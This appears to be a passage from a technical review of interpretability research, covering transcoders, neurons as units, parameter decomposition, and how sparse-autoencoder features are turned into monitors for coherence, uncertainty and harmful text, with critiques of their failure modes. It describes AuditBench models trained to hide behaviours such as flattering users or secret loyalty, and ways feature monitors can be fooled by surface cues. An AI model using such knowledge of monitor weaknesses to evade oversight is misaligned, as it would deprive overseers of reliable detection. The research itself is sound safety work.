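The cause is again the sparsity penalty. Once a feature is active at an early layer, having it contribute to later layers too adds little or nothing to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature at a later layer increases it. If this also happens in language models, CLTs should concentrate their activity in early layers. In GPT-2 Small they did, and the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Single-layer transcoders trained with their losses added together showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while those of single-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly. This evidence is indirect, because nobody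 knows the true circuits of these models.

A lookup table with the right outputs may be good enough for predicting the model's answers on familiar inputs. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model worked out an intermediate result or recalled a memorised answer needs the actual steps, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could lead them to the wrong conclusion.

In 2025, the Anthropic team behind attribution graphs raised the related concern on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that transcoders "shatter" a computation into very small pieces and so can represent it less efficiently than the model does. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved substantially away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.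 The main reasons Lindsey gave were practical, such as the growing need to investigate misbehaviour in deployed models.

### Why neurons returned

Neurons avoid some of these difficulties. They are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training a second network, with its reconstruction error and dependence on random initialisation. Their axes are also not arbitrary, unlike those of the residual stream, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and rotating the axes would change what the model computes. The old objection to neurons was that they are unintelligible and that too many of them take part in any one behaviour.

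Arora, Wu and colleagues tested the second part of this objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". To test a circuit, they held every unit outside the circuit at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also held the units inside the circuit at their average values to check that the preference disappeared.

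On a verb agreement task, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly as few as with SAE features from Llama Scope. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because these often used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons inside it, which made circuits about 100 times larger, and because they used a noisier method of estimating each unit's importance. Arora and colleagues found further support in two Gemma 2 models, but verb agreement is a simple task, so these results are weak evidence of how many neurons harder behaviour requires.

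Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing five of the groups had the expected effects. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not alter the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Neurons can therefore pass the third test, though the 23 were hand-picked and the result does not extend to the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

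### Was superposition a misreading?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues more broadly that the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated things arbitrarily was misread. The superposition hypothesis had persuaded many researchers that neurons do this. Cammarata helped start the study of circuits in neural networks and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

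Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. On this account, architectural faults had overloaded the late layers, and weak tools had made those layers look harder to interpret than they were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined cars with something unrelated.

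Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car feature from this mixture. Cammarata reports that none do, and knows of no other published circuit that fits this pattern.

The essay attributes most remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

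A neuron in a language model such as Qwen3-32B can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each side as a "pole". A neuron with two unrelated functions, one on each side, could therefore count as two clean poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing, and presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

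A few weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. This partly meets the first test, because the strong activations contain most of what matters for the model's predictions.

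AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a language model used them to predict which texts would activate each one. It was right 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish activating texts from random ones, which is much easier than distinguishing them from near misses. In a harder test, the model predicted how strongly a neuron would activate on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. This undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. The test covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

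### Three objections and a test as detectors

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026 study neurons through their outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what this vector contributes to the model's output, and use this to answer three objections.

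The first objection is that neurons activate on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap reply that a neuron rarely *adds* two unrelated concepts at once, doing so in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

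Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This counts against another objection, that neurons can't be compared across layers because models represent concepts differently at each one. It also suggests that many later layers respond to the vector in a similar way, which is relevant to the fourth test.

The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. The researchers largely confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers concluded that a fact can be distributed and still readable.

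The answer to the first objection helps with steering more than monitoring. A monitor can't use the "John" neuron alone to distinguish text about password cracking from text about the Bible. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested both steering and monitoring in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them, their descriptions and their effects on the output, without labelled examples.

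The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in models. Neurons are therefore best suited to detection when labelled examples are missing, for instance when nobody yet knows what misbehaviour to look for.

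### What a single neuron can miss

Even if Cammarata is right about superposition, neurons may not be the model's units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two variables, the first along the direction (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). The directions are at right angles, so the variables are not in superposition. But each neuron responds to both variables, so you need both neurons to tell the variables apart.

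There is evidence of such combinations in image models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, Cammarata's example, and found curve detectors that no individual neuron had revealed. They filled gaps in the set of curves that the known neurons detect. Overloaded late layers do not obviously explain these early-layer detectors. In AlexNet, an older image model, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components of the activations gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons, because the representations were distributed. This is weaker evidence against Cammarata, who agrees that old architectures can produce messy neurons.

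For language models, the disagreement is partly about what counts as one function. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that many neurons activate on several semantically distinct patterns, and that describing each pattern separately predicts their activity better. Cammarata would probably say the "diy" neuron has one function, but a method that groups texts by meaning would probably split its activity into several.

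Distributed variables are a deeper problem, because tests of single neurons can miss them. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.1 along a direction u, and a later layer responds only if the total along u exceeds 0.5. Ablating any one neuron leaves 0.9, so the output does not change, and testing all ten this way would suggest that none of them matters. Ablating six leaves 0.4, which stops the response. A list of ten related neurons, like those Shone and Dunlap found for facts, would be useful here, but the unit that passes the fourth test would be the direction u, which is the kind of unit SAEs were meant to find.

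A neuron's fixed output vector may not have a fixed meaning either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model perform a different task at each of four strengths. Two vectors that each steered the model towards one task could also steer it towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt optimised the vectors to do this, so ordinary neurons may not behave the same way. But a neuron's activation varies in strength and its output is added to other outputs, so one cannot assume that it has the same effect in every setting.

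Finally, these neurons exist only in MLPs. Attention needs a separate account.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights themselves, including those of attention. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in January 2025. The idea is to write a network's weights as a sum of simple components, so that only a few of them are needed on any one input. For example, a layer might multiply its input by the matrix

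W = [3 1; 1 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), one can split W into [3 0; 1 0] and [0 1; 0 3]. The first component does all the work on (1, 0) and the second does all the work on (0, 1). One could also split W into [2 2; 2 2] and [1 −1; −1 1], which have the same sum, but then every input would need both components. The method prefers the first split.

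A more scalable version followed in June 2025. A small auxiliary network estimates how much each component matters on a given input, and training randomly weakens the components it rates as unimportant. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong. Testing many random combinations makes it harder for a component to look unnecessary only because another one compensates for its loss.

In principle, this suits the four tests well. The components add up to the original weights, so little or nothing is lost overall, although the few selected for an input must still reproduce the output by themselves. Removing a component changes the mechanism itself rather than a state it produced. But the result depends on training choices, such as how strongly to favour using few components, and it is unclear how stable a large model's components would be.

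The first demonstrations used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. In November 2025, an extension to transformers recovered the expected two-step circuit in a small model that continues repeated sequences, and found components in GPT-2 Small related to concepts such as golf and basketball. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, and the Qwen models whose neurons Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues examined have more than 200 times as many.

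## How is a coherence signal extracted from features?

Whatever a model's units of computation are, a monitor built from SAE features only needs a score that is reliably higher when the model is in a given state than when it isn't. One such state is coherence, which roughly means that the parts of what the model is doing are consistent with each other. Researchers build coherence monitors in much the same way as monitors for other states.

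### From examples to a monitor

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect two groups of texts that differ in the state of interest, such as answers that stay on the question and answers that drift away from it.
2. Run the model on both groups and encode its activations with an SAE.
3. Pool each feature's strengths over the tokens of a text, usually by taking the maximum or the average, so that each text has one value per feature.
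4. Rank the features by how well their values separate the two groups.
5. Set a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm.
6. Test the monitor on fresh texts.
7. Ablate or amplify the chosen features to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

A monitor doesn't have to pass the last step.

Researchers often rank features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread (the pooled standard deviation). If a feature averages 3 on off-topic answers and 2 on on-topic ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect, but a feature with a large effect can still be a poor monitor. If the values in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 would give an AUROC of only 0.71. This figure is a rough guide, because SAE features are zero most of the time and so don't follow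 bell curves.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

The two groups of texts often differ in more ways than the researcher intended. For instance, researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text, but worked solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". To test how much such words matter, Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into web text without reasoning.

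Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. This range includes small effects and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

For features that the inserted tokens did not activate, a language model searched for counterexamples. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the feature became almost inactive. None of the 248 features tested this way passed. Even a monitor that is right 95% of the time could fail this test, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few failures. The test shows that none of these features tracks reasoning independently of wording, but it does not measure how often they would be wrong on ordinary text.

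Ma and colleagues also show why a sparsity penalty would favour such cues. Suppose activations on reasoning text contain a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction. Everything else that distinguishes reasoning also has a total length of 1, but is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with strength 0.1 along each. All 101 directions are at right angles to each other. Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, the best strength for a feature is its true value minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and the other hundred components are set to zero. This assumes the hundred components vary independently from text to text. If they recurred in fixed combinations, the SAE could learn a feature for each combination.

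Large dictionaries also make false discoveries almost inevitable. Suppose none of an SAE's 16,000 features is related to coherence, and a researcher scores each of them on 50 coherent and 50 incoherent texts. If the features vary independently and continuously, the best one will reach an AUROC of about 0.73 by chance. On new texts, its AUROC would be about 0.5.

The Model-X knockoffs method can limit such false discoveries. It gives every feature a random decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the labels. A single classifier then learns from the features and decoys together, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight. A feature unrelated to the labels is equally likely to have a positive or negative score, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive scores are due to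 chance.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to the sentiment of film reviews, using the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method kept 129 features. The study is small, has a single author, and reports the classifier's accuracy (77.4%) only on its training examples. The guarantee also assumes that the features are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero. A feature can be dropped because another feature carries the same information, so the result does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

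Testing features on data that played no part in choosing them is the best protection against features that look useful only by chance. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose features on one set of texts and confirm them on another. They set each feature's threshold from its activity on unrelated text, then fix the features and thresholds before the final test.

The threshold should also reflect how rare the state is. Suppose 1% of answers are incoherent, and a monitor catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. In 10,000 answers, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. AUROC does not show this, because it does not depend on how common incoherent answers are.

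Interventions can be hard to interpret too. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their top-ranked features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. A fall like this could mean that the feature contributes to reasoning and that they amplified it too much, or only that a strong disturbance harms the model.

### Tokens, passages and steps

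Ordinary SAEs encode one token at a time, but a single token is rarely coherent or incoherent on its own, so researchers pool each feature's activations over many tokens. The pooling method can determine which features they find. Suppose that, in a 100-token answer, one feature has strength 10 on a single token, "wait", and 0 elsewhere, while another has strength 1 throughout. Taking the maximum gives 10 and 1, which favours brief cues. Averaging gives 0.1 and 1, which favours lasting states but can hide a short lapse.

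One alternative is to train features to stay steady. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) reserve a fifth of the dictionary for high-level features. These are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the remaining features supply the details. An extra loss term rewards high-level features for being similar on neighbouring tokens. It also rewards differences between tokens from different texts, because otherwise a feature that never changed would satisfy it perfectly.

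Bhalla and colleagues joined a Latin passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita into one text. The most active features of the temporal SAE changed mainly where the passages met. In an SAE with the same two-part dictionary but no training term that rewards steady features, they changed at almost every token. A sudden change in steady features could therefore reveal a change of subject, but not necessarily a bad argument that stays on its subject. Because the temporal SAE is trained to keep features steady, a steady feature is weak evidence that the model itself represents something steady.

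Wang and colleagues go further and encode whole passages (chunks) of 32 to 512 tokens. They average the activations and then encode the average, instead of encoding each token and averaging the results. The order matters because only a limited number of features can be active at once. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens. Its topic has strength 0.4 on every token, and each token also has a detail of strength 3 in its own direction. If the SAE allows one active feature per input, encoding the tokens separately always activates the feature for the detail, and the topic never appears. In the average, each detail has a strength of only 0.03 while the topic still has 0.4, so the feature for the topic is active instead.

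One version of the SAE is trained to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage in the same document, which makes passage-specific wording less useful. Another reconstructs the average activation of its own passage. Wang and colleagues trained both on activations from Qwen3.5-9B. In the second, 34.8% of randomly chosen features had a stable meaning beyond surface patterns, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

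When passages contained no cue words like "wait", the same version recognised 66% of those with backtracking (giving up one approach and trying another), while an ordinary SAE and a temporal SAE each recognised less than 5%. The temporal SAE was the best at detecting reasoning in the original texts, which still had their cue words. These results support Ma and colleagues' suspicion that token-level features depend heavily on familiar words. However, Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of rewritten passages and did not search for failures feature by feature, so their features might not pass Ma and colleagues' harsher test. Longer passages also make it harder to locate the point where an answer went wrong.

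For text that contains explicit reasoning, the natural unit is a step. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, split solutions at punctuation or line breaks and try to capture only what each step adds. Their encoder is a small language model that takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step as input and outputs a short list of active features. The decoder, another small language model, reconstructs the current step from the problem, the earlier steps and those features. Since the decoder already has the earlier text, the sparsity penalty discourages features from repeating it.

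They then trained classifiers on the features to predict whether a step in a maths solution followed logically from what came before, regardless of whether it was correct, which is close to the everyday meaning of coherence. The best classifier was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% for pooled token-level features and 55.1% for always choosing the more common answer. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, so the classifiers learned to predict how that model would label a step. Pooled token-level features did slightly better at predicting whether a step was *correct* on the same benchmark, at 86.9% against 86.2%.

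The encoder is given each step only after it is written, so the experiment does not support Yang and colleagues' inference that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The encoder is also a separately trained model, so its features describe the text, not the internal state of the model that wrote it.

### What does "coherence" mean here?

The word has no single agreed meaning in this work. Researchers have proposed at least three signals that one could call coherence signals:

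| Signal | What researchers compute | What counts as incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic features | The strength of particular features | Text that has left the question |
| Feature rivalry | Cosine similarities between the directions of active features | Many active features with opposing directions |
| Cluster rating | A language model's judgement of the active features' labels | Labels without a common theme |

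These signals can disagree. If someone asks a model about probability and it writes only about yoga, off-topic features should be active, but the labels of the active features may share a clear theme.

In mathematics, the coherence of a dictionary is the overlap among its directions, often measured as the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them. A trained SAE's coherence is the same whatever text the model is processing, so it can't show whether the model's current state is internally consistent. High coherence in this sense is usually undesirable, and it caused the feature starvation that Chaudhry and colleagues studied.

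### Features that respond to off-topic text

The most detailed evidence on off-topic features comes from an experiment on self-correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions while steering it towards an unrelated subject. In one case, they asked how to calculate a probability while steering the model towards body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering still on, it then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability.

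The model made more than one attempt in 7.4% of steered answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The researchers found no repeated attempts in 7,892 unsteered answers. Four smaller models corrected themselves successfully in fewer than 1% of steered answers.

To find features related to this behaviour, McKenzie and colleagues took one unsteered answer to each of their 38 questions and shuffled them so that each question was paired with the answer to a different one. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs. Only 14 of these were significantly more active on off-topic text, and eight tended to be more active on on-topic text. Some of the labels also have no obvious connection to staying on topic, such as one about acknowledgements sections in academic writing. For these reasons,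 they avoid calling the features off-topic detectors.

Ablating all 26 features reduced the share of answers with repeated attempts by about 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Each condition had almost 4,900 answers, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. As a control, the researchers ablated random features that were active about as often and as strongly, and the share stayed about the same, at 7.9%. The 26 features therefore have some specific influence on self-correction, but about three quarters of the repeated attempts remained after they were ablated.

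The researchers had used the same 38 questions to find the features and to test the ablation, so they repeated the experiment with 20 new questions. The paper's text describes a 30% to 45% fall in successful corrections, but ablating all 26 features reduced the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a fall of about 24%. With roughly 239 answers per condition, that is a drop from 12 successful corrections to 9, far too few to confirm the effect. Ablating only the 18 features that leaned towards off-topic text, or only the eight that leaned the other way, reduced the rate at least as much as ablating all 26, which would be unexpected if the features worked by detecting off-topic text.

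Off-topic text alone is enough to trigger a self-correction. To test whether the model responds to an internal disturbance or only to what it has written, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

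It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. For 447 successful corrections, the researchers compared the relevance of three kinds of text written under steering:

- With no on-topic text to build on, the average score was 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage as long as the model's own corrected text, it was 30.4.
- The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5.

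Ordinary on-topic context thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half might come from an internal mechanism, but it might also arise because the model's own correction is more helpful context than a generic passage. The comparison also included only successful corrections, which favors the model's own text.

The 26 features look moderately promising as a monitoring signal. They were on average 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of self-corrected answers as in answers that needed no correction. But an average doesn't measure how often a monitor would judge individual answers correctly. The written text is also enough to trigger a correction, so someone reading the answer might notice the problem just as well.

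Features could still be useful if they gave an earlier warning. Activations of a separate group of features, chosen because their labels mention things like mistakes and apologies, began to rise shortly before the model started to correct itself. But the off-topic text was already visible by then.

### Agreement among active features

A different approach uses the relations among active features instead of the strength of any one of them. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, suggests that when a model is uncertain, features for competing answers are active together, whereas a confident model has one dominant group of features. The rivalry score for a prompt takes four steps:

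1. Encode the activation at the prompt's last token, at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B.
2. Keep the 50 most active features.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair. Fifty features form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs.
4. Take the 5th percentile of these values, which is roughly the 61st lowest.

If the score is −0.2, about 5% of the pairs have a cosine similarity of −0.2 or less. A lower score means more opposition among the active features. Activation strengths are used only to choose the 50 features, so a barely active feature among them counts as much as a dominant one. The score uses the same cosine similarities as the mathematical coherence of a dictionary, but it includes only the features active on one prompt, so it varies from prompt to prompt.

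Harshavardhan tested the score on 400 factual questions. It predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability the model gave to its most likely next token. This output probability is also easier to obtain. Rivalry could still be useful if it caught errors that the output probability misses, but Harshavardhan did not test the two together.

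Both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each question and measured the entropy of their first words on a scale from 0 to 1. The test included 200 questions with entropy above 0.7 and 200 with entropy below 0.5, so it left out the intermediate cases, where right answers should be hardest to distinguish from wrong ones. The score is meant to measure uncertainty, but the AUROC measures how well it predicts correctness. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) treats uncertainty and correctness as different properties and looks for separate features for each.

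A more basic problem is that the evidence linking rivalry to uncertainty uses a different measure of rivalry from the single-prompt score. In that evidence, two features are rivals if their strengths are negatively correlated across many prompts, so that one tends to be active when the other is not. A feature for films and a feature for football could be rivals just because few questions are about both. The single-prompt score uses only features that are active together. Harshavardhan acknowledges that this score is a proxy, but it may measure something largely unrelated.

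Of the 13 layers tested, only layers 0 and 12 showed a significant difference in rivalry between the high-entropy and low-entropy questions. Even these results are less certain than they appear, because the statistical test treats pairs of features as independent when many pairs share a feature. With 300 features, the maximum used, there are 44,850 pairs, and each feature belongs to 299 of them. Layer 10, which supplied the score for individual prompts, had the largest gap in rivalry, but the gap was not significant. Harshavardhan also chose layer 10 using the same kind of high- and low-entropy questions that the AUROC test then used.

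The difference at layer 0 probably means either that the first layer's attention had already brought in information about the question, or that the prompts ended in different tokens. Harshavardhan instead interprets it as a sign of uncertainty before any attention or MLP has processed the text, which would require the SAE to encode the vectors that represent each token alone. But the measurements come from the last token of each prompt, which is probably the same question mark or formatting marker every time. Without attention, that token would have the same activation, and therefore the same features, whatever the question.

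Harshavardhan also steered the model along the difference between the directions of two rival features. At low strength, this changed 20% of the answers on average, compared with 14% for a random direction, and it had the larger effect for 15 of 20 pairs. A fairer comparison would use the difference between two features that are not rivals, because directions learned by an SAE may affect the output more than random ones, whether or not the features are rivals. Harshavardhan is an independent researcher and the study covers only one small model, so feature rivalry is best treated as an untested idea for now.

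### A language model as judge

A third way to measure agreement is to ask a language model whether the labels of the active features fit together. This method comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models that the researchers trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. One of the tools for uncovering these behaviours lists the SAE features that are active while a model processes 50 general questions. Most of this list would be useless to an investigator, so the researchers filter it:

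1. They take the 50 most active features at each token.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes the features that are about syntax or other low-level patterns.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rates the remaining features at each token from 0 to 1, according to how well they form a specific theme.
4. They discard every token that scores below 0.4.

A token whose features are about tax law, shell companies and auditors should get a high coherence score, while one whose features are about tax law, tennis and volcanoes should get a low one. According to the instructions, a score between 0.4 and 0.6 means a weak theme, and a score of 0.9 or more means at least 85% of the features belong to one theme.

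The rating depends on the features' subject matter as well as their agreement. The instructions tell Claude Haiku 4.5 to reject features about AI models themselves, including their identity and communication style. A set of features that were all about being an AI assistant would therefore score low even though they fit together perfectly. This exclusion makes sense because investigators should not have to sort through many generic features, but it could also hide evidence of behaviours like flattery or self-promotion.

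Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 by trying eleven values on 12 of the models and keeping the one that left the most useful evidence about the hidden behaviours. The threshold therefore reflects usefulness to an investigator, not what people would consider coherent. (The tool as a whole still helped investigators very little.)

The rating also depends on the labels, and Kim, Lee and colleagues found that labels adequately explained only about half of the features in one SAE. A low rating could mean that the labels are wrong, that the active features are mostly noise, or that the model is processing several unrelated things at once. Sheshadri and colleagues assume that noise is the likely cause, which is reasonable for a filter. Before using the rating as a coherence monitor, researchers would have to compare it with independent human judgments of the coherence of texts.

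## Can features show that a model is uncertain or wrong?

A monitor for unreliable answers could look for any of three things:

- Uncertainty, where the model spreads its probability over several answers. Output entropy measures this directly.
- Missing knowledge, where the model never learned the relevant fact or cannot recall it.
- Error, where the answer is false or contradicts the documents it should rely on.

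Uncertainty, error and lack of knowledge are easy to confuse because they often occur together. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a model that gives Sydney a probability of 95% is wrong without being uncertain. A model that gives Canberra 40% and three other cities 20% each is uncertain, but its most likely answer is right. A model that lacks knowledge of a town may still identify its country correctly from the name.

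Output entropy is least useful for confident errors, which models often make on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on this benchmark, entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.52 in four models, while linear probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. However, the benchmark supplied the right and wrong answers that the probes classified. The result therefore shows that activations differ between true and false answers, but not that a probe can predict a model's own mistakes.

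The probes also transferred poorly. In three instruction-tuned models, they averaged 0.63 to 0.69 on other factual questions. On HaluEval, a benchmark of AI-generated hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), they did worse than chance.

### Sorting questions by confidence and correctness

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* tries to separate features for uncertainty from features for error. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 7,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest output entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the middle half. This gave four groups:

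| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

They then compared how active each feature was at the last token of the prompt. A feature that is more active in group C than in group A may be related to uncertainty, because the model is right in both groups but less confident in C. A feature that is more active in group B than in A may be related to error, because the model is confident in both groups but wrong in B. Features that passed only the first comparison counted as uncertainty features, and those that passed only the second counted as incorrectness features. The study calls features that passed both "confounded".

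To check how much this depended on the cut-offs, the researchers also split all the questions at the median entropy. The table shows how many features they found with the original cut-offs and what share stayed in the same class under the looser split:

| Type of feature | Llama: number | Llama: kept class | Gemma: number | Gemma: kept class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 700 | 38.7% | 7,766 | 61.1% |
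| Incorrectness | 255 | 7.5% | 3,778 | 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 90.2% | 934 | 63.1% |

In the larger sample, only about 19 of Llama's 255 incorrectness features kept their class, and most of the others were reclassified as confounded. The researchers argue that the original cut-offs pick out the cleanest cases. A simpler explanation is that most of these features always had a weak link to uncertainty, which the test could detect only with more questions. Failing to find a link in the smaller sample was not good evidence that there was none. Comparing only confident answers doesn't fully remove differences in confidence, because wrong answers in the most confident quarter probably still have slightly higher entropy than right ones.

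The counts are also uncertain, because the researchers tested thousands of features at a p-value threshold of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. With a two-sided test, about 250 of every 10,000 unrelated features would seem significantly more active on wrong answers by chance, so a large share of the incorrectness features could be false discoveries. The confounded features had to pass two comparisons, which is less likely to happen by chance, but the comparisons are not independent because both use group A.

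A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Cho and colleagues applied it to 24,576 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small, and 307 of them still correlated with correctness. Even the strongest feature explained less than 6% of the variance in the labels, compared with at least 35% for linear probes. At least in this small model, information about correctness seems to be spread over many features.

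### What ablating these features does

The researchers next ablated up to five features of each type per layer, one at a time, at the last token. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so the ablation changed nothing else.

Ablating a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. But 63 of the 160 tested in Llama could be ablated without reducing accuracy, and ablating them lowered entropy. The study's description of uncertainty features as functionally essential, which it bases on the large drops, is therefore too strong for the group as a whole. The feature whose ablation lowered Llama's accuracy most was in the last layer, where features act almost directly on the scores of the four answers. Ablating it might disrupt the choice among A, B, C and D even if the feature has no special role in representing uncertainty.

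In Llama, 68% of the 137 incorrectness features tested caused almost no change in accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42% of the 195 tested caused no change, and the average change was −0.01 points.

In Llama, ablating any one of 55 confounded features lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. Ablating all 55 together on the held-out half of MMLU raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and reduced average entropy by 75%. Ablating random features that had passed the same screen had almost no effect. In Gemma, ablating 39 confounded features reduced entropy by 47% but raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, or about 14 questions out of 7,000.

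The fall in entropy is not necessarily an improvement. Llama became much more confident but was still wrong on 37% of the questions, so its output probabilities may have become less useful for spotting errors. When the researchers selected features only for lowering entropy, accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

### Withholding doubtful answers

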